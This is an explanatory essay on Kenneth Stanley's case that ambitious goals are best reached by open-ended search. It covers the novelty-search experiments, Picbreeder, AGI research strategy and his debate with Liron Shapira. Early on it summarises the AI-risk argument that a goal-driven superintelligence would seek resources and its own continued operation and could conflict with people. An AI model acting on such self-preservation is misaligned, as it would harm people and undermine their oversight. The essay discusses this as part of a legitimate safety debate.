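# Kenneth Stanley's open-endedness objection to the picture of AI as a goal-maximizer

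## What novelty search showed and what Stanley and Lehman concluded from it

Kenneth Stanley is a computer scientist who works on evolutionary algorithms and on open-endedness, the ability of a process to keep producing new and interesting things without a final destination. He argues that people rarely achieve ambitious things by aiming at them, and he uses this argument against the common picture of advanced AI as a goal-maximizer.

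The goal-maximizer picture treats an advanced AI as an agent that chooses whatever actions best achieve some fixed goal. This leads to worry because the goal may leave out much that people care about, and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) would pursue it hard anyway. Writers on AI risk also argue that agents with very different goals would have use for the same means, such as resources and their own continued operation, a thesis they call instrumental convergence. On this view, even a dull goal could bring a superintelligence into conflict with the people around it.

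Stanley makes two claims in reply. The first is that setting general intelligence as a research target and measuring progress towards it is a poor way to achieve it. The second is that a superintelligence would be an open-ended explorer rather than a maximizer of goals. Someone could accept either claim without the other, and Stanley does not conclude that an open-ended AI would be safe. He defended his view in a debate, released in January 2025, with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*.

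The evidence behind both claims is older. It comes from experiments at the University of Central Florida, where Stanley was a professor before he led an open-endedness team at OpenAI, and from *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, his 2015 book with Joel Lehman.

### How novelty search works

An evolutionary algorithm searches for a solution by breeding candidates. It starts with a population of, say, 250 small neural networks that could each steer a robot. The program tests and scores each one, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats. Usually the score, called fitness, measures how close a candidate comes to what the researcher wants. Stanley calls this goal an objective, meaning a target not yet achieved, towards which someone measures and rewards progress.

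In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley use a Chinese finger trap to explain deception, the case where steps that increase fitness lead away from the objective. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the trap, and the way out begins with pushing them together. A stepping stone is a discovery that makes further discoveries reachable, and they object that fitness does not reward stepping stones that look unlike the goal.

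Their remedy, novelty search, dates from Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. It leaves the breeding alone and replaces the score. The researcher first decides what counts as a candidate's behaviour and writes it down as numbers; for a robot in a maze, the two coordinates of the place where it stops. The program keeps an archive, a permanent record of behaviours that were new when they appeared. After each trial it compares the new behaviour with the archive and the current population, finds the k most similar ones, and averages the distances:

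ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours, and dist is whatever measure of difference the researcher chose. A high ρ means that x lies in a sparse region, where few candidates have been. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. High-scoring candidates become parents, and any candidate above a threshold also enters the archive, so repeating a behaviour gives a low score. The threshold falls by 5% when 2,500 trials pass without an entry and rises by 20% when more than four candidates enter within 2,500 trials. The program checks whether a robot has reached the exit only so that it can stop the search.

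A small maze shows the difference. The start is at (0, 0) and the exit is at (0, 10). A corridor runs from the start towards the exit but ends in a wall just past (0, 8). The route to the exit goes sideways to (6, 0), up to (6, 10) and back across. The archive holds three earlier stopping places at (0, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 7). To keep the arithmetic short, k is 2 and novelty is measured only against the archive.

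| Robot | Stops at | Distance to exit | Distances to two nearest in archive | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 8) | 2.0 | 1 and 4 | 2.5 |
| B | (0, 5) | 5.0 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| C | (6, 0) | 11.7 | 6 and 7.2 | 6.6 |

Selecting for fitness favors A, which is stuck in the dead end, and ranks C last because it is farther from the exit than a robot that never moved. Selecting for novelty favors C. If A and C both enter the archive, then in the next round a robot that returns to the dead end at (0, 8) scores only 0.5 for novelty, while a descendant of C that reaches (6, 4) scores 5, although it is still 8.5 from the exit.

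Novelty search differs from trying everything because a vast number of networks stop at the same spot and so count as one behaviour. Its breeding algorithm, Stanley's NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), also starts with tiny networks and adds parts over the generations, so simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones. Novelty search does maximize its own novelty score, and people dispute whether that makes novelty an objective. In Stanley's usage it does not, because the score doesn't specify a particular outcome to reach.

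### The mazes and the walking robot

In the 2008 experiment, a simulated robot had 400 time steps to get within five units of a maze's exit. Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT three ways with the same settings, scoring robots by how close they got to the exit, by how novel their stopping places were, or at random. Each run could try up to 250,000 robots, and each method got 40 runs per maze.

On the medium maze, fitness-based search and novelty search both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average and fitness-based search needed 56,334. Random scoring succeeded in 21 runs. On the hard maze, the route first leads well away from the exit. Fitness-based search succeeded there in 3 runs of 40, random scoring in 4, and novelty search in 39, after 35,109 trials on average. The 2011 paper reports the same runs, so the two papers describe a single maze experiment, though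 Lehman and Stanley also cite a 2009 independent replication by Mouret.

Fitness-based search did no better than chance on the hard maze because Lehman and Stanley built that maze to be deceptive. This is a fair way to test a mechanism, but it doesn't estimate how common deceptive problems are among those people care about.

Novelty search also relied on a person to define a robot's behaviour as the place where it stops. Because the exit is one place inside a walled area, a search that fills the area with stopping places will probably reach it. *Agent Spaces* (2021) makes the general objection that a person supplies the behaviour function, so the exploration and the final reward both depend on that person's beliefs. Lehman and Stanley tested how much the description and the walls mattered. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze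 in 11 of 40 runs. When they removed two outer walls, so that a robot could wander off into empty space, novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2, which is not a significant difference. But recording 200 positions along the robot's path worked about as well as recording one.

So the size of the description seems to matter less than how many ways there are to behave differently without getting anywhere. Later work suggests the same. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) warns that novelty search can do badly when the behaviour space is vast or has dimensions unrelated to the task. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls the description of behaviour the most challenging part of the method and reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains.

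*Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015) is the best check on the maze result. It tested six methods on six mazes, with 30 runs each. About 30% of the space was irrelevant to reaching the exit in the original hard maze, compared with 99.5% in an open one. The two best methods were hybrids. One added the novelty and fitness scores with equal weight, and the other favoured candidates that no rival beat on both. Each did significantly better than pure novelty or pure fitness. A mix with 75% novelty offered little over novelty alone.

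In these mazes, it helped to keep the goal but rely on it less. That fits poorly with the line Lehman and Stanley use to sum up both their papers: "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." But the papers are more cautious than the slogan. Lehman and Stanley had already proposed using novelty search to find a rough solution and an objective to refine it, and had said that novelty search is no easier to set up than fitness-based search. In 2011 they called it "not a panacea" and warned readers against concluding that it is better than objective-based search.

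The second experiment in the 2011 paper is less tidy and perhaps more persuasive. A simulated two-legged robot, with no torso and no sensors except a contact switch in each foot, had 15 seconds to walk. Fitness was the distance covered, while novelty was based on the position of the robot's centre of mass at each second. Over 50 runs per method, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 2.57, compared with an average of 2.88 metres for fitness-based search. The best walkers covered 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. The deception in this task comes from the physics rather than from a dead end drawn by hand. A leg swing that might develop into a stride at first makes the robot fall, so selection for distance eliminates it. Four fifths of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while over 40% of the fitness runs settled on a gait of fewer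 than four steps.

Researchers who evolve walkers usually help fitness-based search by enforcing symmetry or rhythm, or by making the task easier at first. Lehman and Stanley gave neither method such help, so they compared novelty search with a weaker form of objective-based search than an engineer who knew something about walking would use.

### Picbreeder and the Skull

Stanley recalls in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 130* that his doubts about objectives came from Picbreeder, a website opened in 2007 that let visitors breed pictures. A small network generated each picture by converting the coordinates of each point into a shade or colour. Visitors picked the pictures they liked, and the program mutated those pictures' networks with NEAT to produce a new set. They could publish a result, and anyone else could continue breeding from it.

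In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) counted over 7,500 images published by August 2010. Of these, 88.1% branched from an earlier image or someone else's. A published image had on average 151 generations behind it, far more than the roughly 20 one person typically managed in a sitting. The images included recognizable faces, animals and planets.

Their figures on ratings give the argument mixed support. Most top-rated images had parents that were not top-rated, so keeping only the top-rated images would have prevented most of the later successes. But top-rated images had an average of 0.37 top-rated children each, compared with 0.09 for images overall. Ratings were therefore useful for choosing which images to develop next, but a poor basis for deciding which to discard.

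The most famous Picbreeder image, the Skull, took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the users who chose them were not looking for a skull. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested what happens when a skull is the target. They ran the same algorithm on the same kind of network with six Picbreeder images as targets, and measured pixel-by-pixel similarity to the target instead of having users choose. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with populations of 150 compared with 15 in Picbreeder.

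| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Average generations, as target | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections, as target (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 (5) |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 (7) |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 (16) |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – (12) |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – (75) |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – (57) |

NEAT had produced every one of these images before, so it was capable of producing them. Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to the use of a target. They answer the complaint that comparing pixels is crude by arguing that a better measure of likeness would do worse, because the early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye and a better measure would penalize them more. This seems right for any measure of likeness, but it does not cover a scoring method that uses knowledge of how pictures develop, which is closer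 to what a person with a goal has.

The comparison is also lopsided, because Picbreeder's users never had to produce the Skull. It became a target only after they had produced it, because it was remarkable. Woolley and Stanley concede that NEAT has found the Skull only once, and that a person trying to re-evolve it from scratch faces a virtually impossible task. They reply that Picbreeder should be judged by its steady supply of interesting images, of which the Skull is one. That is reasonable, but then the experiment shows that a chosen image is hard to reach, and gives no reason to think open-ended search would reach it either.

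In 2025, a different method succeeded. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, trained a network on the Skull with conventional gradient descent, the standard technique of adjusting connection weights step by step to reduce an error. The network reproduced the image exactly. Making the Skull a target therefore doesn't by itself put it out of reach, and the 2011 failure came from combining that objective with that evolutionary search.

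The surviving point is about quality. Woolley and Stanley had noticed that even the successful copies were bloated, with two to five times as many connections as the originals for the simplest images. Kumar and colleagues find something similar in the network trained by gradient descent, which builds the picture from redundant, tangled pieces, while the evolved network is nearly modular. They expect such tangles to hamper later learning and creativity, but they say explicitly that they are not arguing that Picbreeder's search is the better method. It also matters that gradient descent had the finished picture to copy, since nobody looking for a cure for cancer has a finished cure to copy.

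### The argument of the book

*Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* carries these results over to science, education and careers. Hersh (2015), in *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!*, a mathematician's enthusiastic review, quotes the thesis: "the greatest achievements become less likely when they are made objectives". Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. An ambitious objective depends on stepping stones that nobody has yet found.
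2. Those stepping stones usually do not resemble the objective.
3. A measure of progress rewards resemblance or nearness to the objective, so people who follow it pass the stepping stones by.
4. Hence pursuing an ambitious objective by measured progress tends to prevent its achievement.
5. A search that collects whatever is new and interesting keeps the stepping stones, and so arrives at great achievements, though not at ones chosen in advance.

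The book's standard example is the computer. On The Jim Rutt Show, Stanley asks listeners to imagine the cleverest people of 5,000 years ago trying to build one. They would fail because they had no electricity, and they would not discover it, since nothing about a computer would lead them to look for it. The people who later developed vacuum tubes were pursuing other interests.

The argument makes an exception for modest objectives, those whose prerequisites already exist. Stanley's examples are making lunch and upgrading a company's software, as opposed to curing cancer or creating AI. He agrees with Rutt, the host, that by about 1940 the computer was only a few steps away, and that a wartime objective was then enough to finish it. The exception is sensible, but if every planned success is classed as modest after the fact, none can count against the theory. The theory therefore needs a way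 to tell beforehand which objectives are ambitious, but people often disagree about whether the prerequisites exist.

Stanley's claim about deception has a similar problem. He says that all hard problems are deceptive, since otherwise they would not be hard. But Lehman and Stanley had defined a deceptive problem as one that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not solve in reasonable time, which makes the claim nearly true by definition. Some problems have a reliable measure of progress and are hard only because solving them is long and expensive. In their 2011 paper, Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that specialists disagree about deception. Some think the field exaggerates it, while one thinks that only problems with some deception are challenging at all. Premise 3 depends on how often measures of progress mislead badly, which the maze experiments cannot establish.

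Critics of the book have mostly attacked the maze example. A commenter on the LessWrong review, *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, points out that A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, gets through mazes far more efficiently if it has a good rule of thumb for estimating the remaining distance. Rutt raises Trémaux's algorithm, which marks the passages already taken and always finds the way out. Stanley answers that the maze is a metaphor for spaces the searcher knows nothing about, and that institutions really do guide their decisions by crude single numbers such as yearly profit or test scores.

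Scientists, however, know a good deal about where they are searching. Stanley relies on this himself when he argues that institutions should put more trust in experts' trained sense of what is interesting, which is hard to put into numbers. He treats novelty as only a stand-in for that judgement, because almost everything interesting is new but much that is new is not interesting. The controlled experiments tested only this stand-in, and only on robots. Picbreeder did involve human judgement, but had no comparison group of users working towards set targets under the same conditions. For research funding and schools, the evidence in the book consists of historical examples and an analogy. Hersh reports many advances that came out of open-ended research, but nobody can compare the two policies without also counting the open-ended work that led nowhere.

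Stanley takes the analogy a long way when he applies it to schools. He expects efforts to raise test scores to stall well short of their goal, because in such a complicated system a rising score most likely leads to a dead end. He could be right, but he is extrapolating from mazes and pictures, and it is easy to find other explanations for stalled scores.

In conversation, Stanley claims less for the idea than his admirers do. Hersh takes the book to show that people with a really hard problem, such as cancer, do better to look for something new and interesting than to stick to what seems to bring them closer to a solution. Stanley tells Rutt that following the interesting is a gamble for people who can accept losing, and that it doesn't guarantee a solution to any particular problem. He says that someone who wants to get into graduate school and wanders about doing interesting things may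 end up somewhere better, but may well not get in.

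## Stanley's case against objective-driven AGI research

Stanley applies the same argument to his own field. Most researchers who hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of things people can, train systems to raise a score and judge new methods by their scores. If ambitious objectives are usually deceptive, AGI should be a clear case.

Stanley makes three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that when researchers agree on benchmarks (standard tests with a score) and on what counts as progress, they drop ideas that score badly now but might have led to later advances. The second is that open-endedness is a route to general intelligence. The third is that open-endedness is also part of general intelligence, so a machine without it would be incomplete however many problems it solved.

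### From the 2017 essay to AI Debate 2

In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) argue from evolution that open-ended processes could be a route to artificial intelligence. They treat evolution as an algorithm that has run once, for billions of years, and has produced every living thing, including human minds. A brain has trillions of connections, but they think the rules that let brains evolve might be fairly short, so a researcher who programmed an open-ended process might get intelligence without designing it. They contrast this approach with AI research, where they saw people optimizing towards specific performance targets almost everywhere.

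Evolution shows that a process without a target can produce intelligence, but not that this is the only way or that we have the resources to use it. Stanley and his coauthors argue that nature need not be the only open-ended system, just as birds are not the only things that fly. By the same reasoning, evolution need not be the only way to produce a mind.

Stanley and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody had a working open-ended algorithm. Novelty search and its successors stop producing anything interesting within days, because a maze or a walking robot offers only so many things to do. Natural evolution keeps going because its solutions create new problems to solve. Trees, for example, were one way of surviving, and their existence made giraffes possible. Brant and Stanley had tried to imitate this by evolving mazes together with the robots that solve them, but Stanley and colleagues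 consider all such attempts far short of nature. They also present open-endedness as a grand challenge alongside curing cancer, which is a little awkward because the book warns against that kind of ambitious objective.

Stanley and his coauthors support their claim about what intelligence is by pointing to people, who invent new problems as well as solving old ones, and who make art and music without trying to solve a problem. They conclude that definitions of intelligence as problem-solving leave out a core component. This conclusion is partly a choice about how to use the word "intelligence". It also doesn't support their claim about research strategy, because a laboratory could accept that AGI must be open-ended and then make open-endedness its objective.

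Stanley also made the point about people at *AI Debate 2*, an online event on 23 December 2020 moderated by the AI critic Gary Marcus. Stanley was by then a research manager at OpenAI, and his slides were titled "Open-Endedness, Evolution, and AI". According to the news site Synced, he granted that machines can solve problems but called human abilities "still very unique". He thought researchers neglected some dimensions of intelligence, including divergence, preserving diversity and collecting stepping stones. *Thoughts on AI Debate 2*, a viewer's blog post, gives much the same account of his message and reports that each panellist had three minutes. Neither account mentions Stanley attacking benchmarks or predicting that deep learning would fail.

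Stanley made the argument about benchmarks and consensus elsewhere too, including in interviews on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk from 2021 on. He sees the same mechanism in evolutionary algorithms, where selecting for performance discards stepping stones that don't yet improve the score. Reviewers who ask whether a new method beats the best published result may likewise reject a promising but immature method, and the more widely a field agrees on its tests, the fewer chances such a method has to be developed. This is plausible but very hard to check, because nobody keeps a record of rejected methods that would have led to advances.

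### Novelty that an observer can learn from

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make the strongest later version of the case in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They all worked at Google DeepMind, so the criticism came from within the mainstream. They replace the loose idea of interestingness with a definition that someone could in principle check.

A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, programs or strategies. An observer studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

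- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a T′ still further on with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: for any T and any t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Hughes and colleagues use the example of a system that designs aircraft. Suppose an engineering student studies the designs and makes these errors (the numbers are invented):

| Designs studied | Error on design 10 | Error on design 20 | Error on design 30 |
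|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 22 |

The errors grow along each row, so a more surprising design always lies ahead, and they shrink down each column, so studying helps. A mouse would find the designs new but couldn't learn from them, so its errors would not shrink down the columns. For an alien who already knew all of aerospace, the errors would not grow along the rows. Random static on a television also fails, because the viewer soon learns how often each kind of dot appears, and after that no later screen is harder to predict than the next one.

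The argument that superintelligence must be open-ended in this sense starts from the premise that a superhuman intelligence must do a wide range of things better than any human, including making discoveries. Training on a fixed collection of human text will not be enough, because at some point the system has to create knowledge that the collection lacks and test it against evidence. This seems right, but the definition requires endless novelty, which is more than the argument needs. A superintelligence might only have to keep producing novelty for long enough. Hughes and colleagues themselves allow for systems that are open-ended only for a limited time, such as AdA, a game-playing agent whose novelty levels off after about a month of training.

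Another of their examples, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, is harder to reconcile with Stanley's argument. They count it as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised human experts and that the experts could learn from. But AlphaGo learned by playing against itself with winning as the goal, so by this definition a system can be open-ended while pursuing a fixed objective.

### The record of models trained on objectives

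Hughes and colleagues also credit most of the recent progress in AI to foundation models, large models that learn from broad collections of data. These models learn from explicit objectives. First, the training program scores a language model on how well it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded answers, such as code that passes its tests, more likely. Developers track progress on benchmarks throughout.

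Models built this way have gone from completing sentences to doing long software tasks and solving open problems in mathematics. In 2017, Stanley and colleagues did not see human-level general AI within reach, and described the field's focus on objective performance as almost the opposite of how an open-ended system works. The field then made its fastest progress by continuing to focus on objective performance, and some of the companies responsible, including OpenAI, had named AGI as their goal.

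One possible answer is that the training data already contain the results of open-ended discovery. People found the stepping stones over centuries and wrote them down, and a model that learns to predict their writing gets the results without the search. Stanley comes close to this argument in the 2025 paper on the Skull, which he co-wrote. In it, Kumar and colleagues compare the evolved network to a human brain, and the trained copy to a language model that imitates the brain's output. They call the analogy imperfect, and the wider argument is a reconstruction on Stanley's behalf. It can be tested, though, because Kumar and colleagues expect models with badly organized knowledge to be clumsy at the borders of what people know, where there is little to imitate. The results in mathematics count against that prediction, at least in a subject where answers are easy to check.

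He could also answer that nobody planned the success. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, grew out of years of earlier work on recurrent networks and attention. Stanley, who did not co-write that paper, tells the same kind of story about vacuum tubes and the computer. The transformer's designers were indeed working on machine translation rather than AGI, but they did have an objective, and they made their case with translation scores. The example therefore fits the view that ambitious achievements rest on work done for other reasons, but it fits badly with the view that benchmarks keep researchers from finding stepping stones.

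### What training on an objective does to a network

Kumar and colleagues ask whether training on an objective damages a network in ways its score doesn't show. They call the tangles in the trained Skull network a *fractured entangled representation*, in which the network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces and mixes up ideas that should be separate. A *unified factored representation* stores each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. They suspect that conventional training tends to produce fractured entangled representations in large models too.

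For a fair comparison, they gave the trained copy the same layered structure as the evolved Skull network, with random starting weights. They then drew what every internal unit of each network computes. Left-right symmetry appears early in the evolved network and persists through its layers, but it appears only at the output of the copy. They also varied one weight at a time. Changing some weights in the evolved network opens the skull's mouth or makes it wink, while such changes in the copy just distort the picture. They found the same contrast with two other Picbreeder images.

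These networks differ in more than their objective. Picbreeder had human users, and its algorithm grew networks from very small beginnings; Kumar and colleagues say they don't know how much the growth matters. Findings from three small pictures also may not apply to large language models. As a hint that they might, Kumar and colleagues offer GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong, as if it had separate ways of adding. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, which could mean that the flaw was gone or that more data had hidden it.

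Lehman and Stanley (2026) found in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* that the difference does have practical consequences. They retrained networks on one part of a picture, moving it towards a variant, such as a skull with an open mouth, and then back. After each of 30 cycles, they measured the damage to the rest of the picture. The Picbreeder networks showed less damage than conventionally trained ones on four variants that suited the Picbreeder networks' structure, even though Lehman and Stanley had tuned the conventional networks to do well. All the networks forgot heavily when the variant was an X painted on one side of the skull.

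But a second objective may fix the problem. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, trained a network to copy the Picbreeder butterfly while also minimizing a second error, which measures how badly a small helper network reconstructs the main network's internal activity after compressing it. Regular patterns survive compression better, so the training favours them, and the network's internal pictures became visibly more regular. The team also tried the method on a modular arithmetic problem, where networks typically memorize the examples long before they learn the general rule. In the median comparison, adding the second error to a standard technique cut the training needed to learn the rule by a factor of about 12.

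Sheppard and colleagues suggest that good representations may not require open-ended search, although the earlier paper had hinted that they might. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) similarly reports that gradient descent finds networks built from reusable parts if their depth and connectivity fall within a narrow range. Tangled representations therefore seem to come from particular ways of pursuing an objective rather than from having one.

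### Searches that keep both a score and an archive

Zhang and colleagues tested the value of stepping stones in a setting closer to AI research. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for editing and running code. The agent rewrites its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. Every version that can still edit code enters an archive. The system can choose any agent in the archive as the next parent, but it is more likely to choose one that scores well and has few offspring. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and compared it with simpler versions of the system.

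| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The full system far outperforms the version with no archive, but that version is a weak baseline because it must build on its latest change even when the change made it worse. Building on the best agent so far closes about three fifths of the gap on SWE-bench and two thirds on Polyglot. Keeping the weaker ancestors seems to add the rest, which on Polyglot amounts to four tasks out of 50. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they give a single figure for each simpler version.

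The result still points in Stanley's favour. Two agents in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a search that always built on the best agent would have abandoned those lines. But the full system uses the benchmark throughout. The comparison shows that a search with an objective does better if it keeps some of its failures. It does not include a version that selects for novelty alone.

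DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), makes a similar compromise. A user typically supplies a program that scores candidate solutions, and a language model proposes changes to some of the better ones (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve stores candidates in a way inspired by MAP-Elites, though DeepMind gives few details. MAP-Elites sorts candidates into cells by their features and keeps the best in each cell, so that different kinds survive. It belongs to a family of algorithms that appeared after novelty search and combine novelty with a measure of quality.

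*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known matrix multiplication method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. These results don't show how much the preserved diversity contributed, because the language models and scoring programs matter too.

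Finding the right score to optimize can take exploration. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Stanley could welcome this exploration, but faster matrix multiplication was a target from the start.

### Picbreeder with a model in place of people

If objectives were the main obstacle to discovery, removing them should help a lot. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder for *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) and let Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can interpret images, choose which pictures to breed. They gave it a description of the site but no target. In each session, the model chose parents from 15 pictures at a time for 20 generations and then published one picture. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and they did six runs for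 each setting.

They measured how much the published pictures varied in appearance, how much their model-written captions varied in meaning, and how well the pictures matched a list of 1,824 common objects. Higher is better in each column.

| Who chose | Spread in appearance | Spread in meaning | Match to objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.080 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.087 |
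| Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.088 |
| People, on the original site | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.089 |

On its own, the model made more recognizable pictures than random choice did, but with hardly more variety, and it published dozens of near-copies of the same few forms. Earle and colleagues then wrote 1,000 personalities into its instructions and drew one at random for each session. This raised the variety of meaning to the human level, but 10 to 20% of the pictures in the resulting archives were busy patterns that people can't interpret. People also made bolder jumps between subjects. One human lineage went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while the model reached its car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

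The project's website, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, adds a skull that the model evolved. Changing its weights distorts the picture less than in the network trained by gradient descent, but unlike in the original Picbreeder skull, no weight neatly controls the mouth or an eye. The model had no target and used the same kind of breeding algorithm, so much of Picbreeder's success probably came from the taste of its users. This supports Stanley's emphasis on human judgements of interestingness and counts against the idea that dropping the objective is enough. Earle and colleagues did not give the model a target for comparison, so they can't say whether one would have helped or hurt. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse in the same role, focusing even more on perfecting a few forms.

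## Whether a superintelligence would be an optimizer, debated with Liron Shapira

In Doom Debates' *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments*, an interviewer introduces Liron Shapira as an investor, an entrepreneur and a "doomer", someone who worries about what superintelligent AI could do to humanity. Shapira also belongs to PauseAI, a volunteer organization. In *Debate with a former OpenAI Research Team Lead*, a 157-minute debate with Stanley that Doom Debates released on 6 January 2025, he set out to challenge Stanley's claim that goals won't guide a superintelligent AI.

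That claim matters to Shapira because his fear of AI rests on its ability to get what it aims for. He calls this ability optimization power in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026). An agent has a lot of it if its actions bring about the outcome it aimed for, regardless of the weather or what other agents are trying to do. Shapira expects optimization power to grow rapidly, as computing power has. Because everyone shares one world, an agent that achieves its goal may prevent others from achieving theirs.

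Stanley thinks the most distinctive feature of human intelligence is prolific creativity. He made a similar point in a keynote quoted in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, saying that understanding human-level intelligence requires understanding creativity. He argues that creativity is divergent, meaning that it produces many different results and has no destination. He names only two processes that work this way on a grand scale, natural evolution and civilization. In his view, a superintelligence must be open-ended, because an AI without this kind of creativity would lack what is most distinctive about human intelligence. He concludes that people who picture a superintelligence as an optimizer will misjudge it and prepare for the wrong dangers.

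The conclusion also requires that an open-ended system can't be an optimizer. But AlphaGo, which Hughes and colleagues count as open-ended, played to win. Civilization has no final destination, but it is full of people and companies with goals, and much of what it produces comes from their efforts to reach those goals. So an open-ended system can contain optimizers, and a superintelligence might resemble one of them.

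### Survival as an objective or a constraint

Some people object that open-endedness is just another objective. Stanley and Shapira debated this using the example of evolution. If evolution's objective is to survive and reproduce, then the most creative process known is an optimizer.

Stanley answers that survival doesn't fit his definition of an objective, because the first cell already survived and reproduced. He therefore calls it a constraint that every lineage has to keep meeting. Shapira offers the eye as a counterexample. If an animal has a patch of light-sensitive cells, a mutation that makes the patch more sensitive may help the animal survive. Selection then improves eyes in small steps, much as gradient descent reduces an error.

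Stanley accepts this for small changes but not for the history of life as a whole. People have fewer offspring than bacteria and a smaller total mass, so by those measures they are no improvement. Much of evolution is escaping competition by finding a new way to live. He also points to bilateral symmetry, the matching left and right sides seen in flatworms. It came early and was crucial for intelligence later, but an intelligence test given to flatworms would have shown no progress.

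Calling survival a constraint leaves out the competition among the animals that meet it. Suppose one animal in a thousand carries a variant that gives it 1% more offspring than the others. If bad luck doesn't eliminate the variant early, half of a large population will carry it after about 700 generations, even though animals without it survive and reproduce throughout. This is optimization in the ordinary sense, and it explains how eyes evolved. But selection favours whatever reproduces better than its current rivals in its current surroundings, and evolution itself keeps changing both. Stanley is right about the larger pattern, because no single score rises steadily from the first cell to the human brain.

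Stanley is less convincing when he says that what matters in evolution is what is interesting. A thing is interesting only if somebody finds it so, and for most of evolution's history there was nobody to do that. Evolution shows that a process can produce enormous variety without a target, but it gives little evidence about a mind that chooses its next project out of interest.

### Searching and choosing

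How an agent searches for options is separate from how it chooses among them. A drug company may screen thousands of unfamiliar compounds without knowing which will be useful, then develop the one it expects to make the most money. If Stanley is right that ambitious goals require exploration, a goal-maximizer that understood this would explore.

Coherence theorems concern the choosing. People often cite them as a reason to expect advanced AI to be a maximizer. The best known comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It assumes an agent that meets four conditions:

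- It can compare any two gambles.
- Its preferences don't run in circles.
- It treats no outcome as infinitely better or worse than another.
- If it prefers one gamble to another, it still does when someone mixes both with the same third gamble in the same proportion.

The theorem proves that one can then assign a number u, called a utility, to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

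EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on. The theorem doesn't restrict what the agent values, and it doesn't prove that any real agent will meet the conditions.

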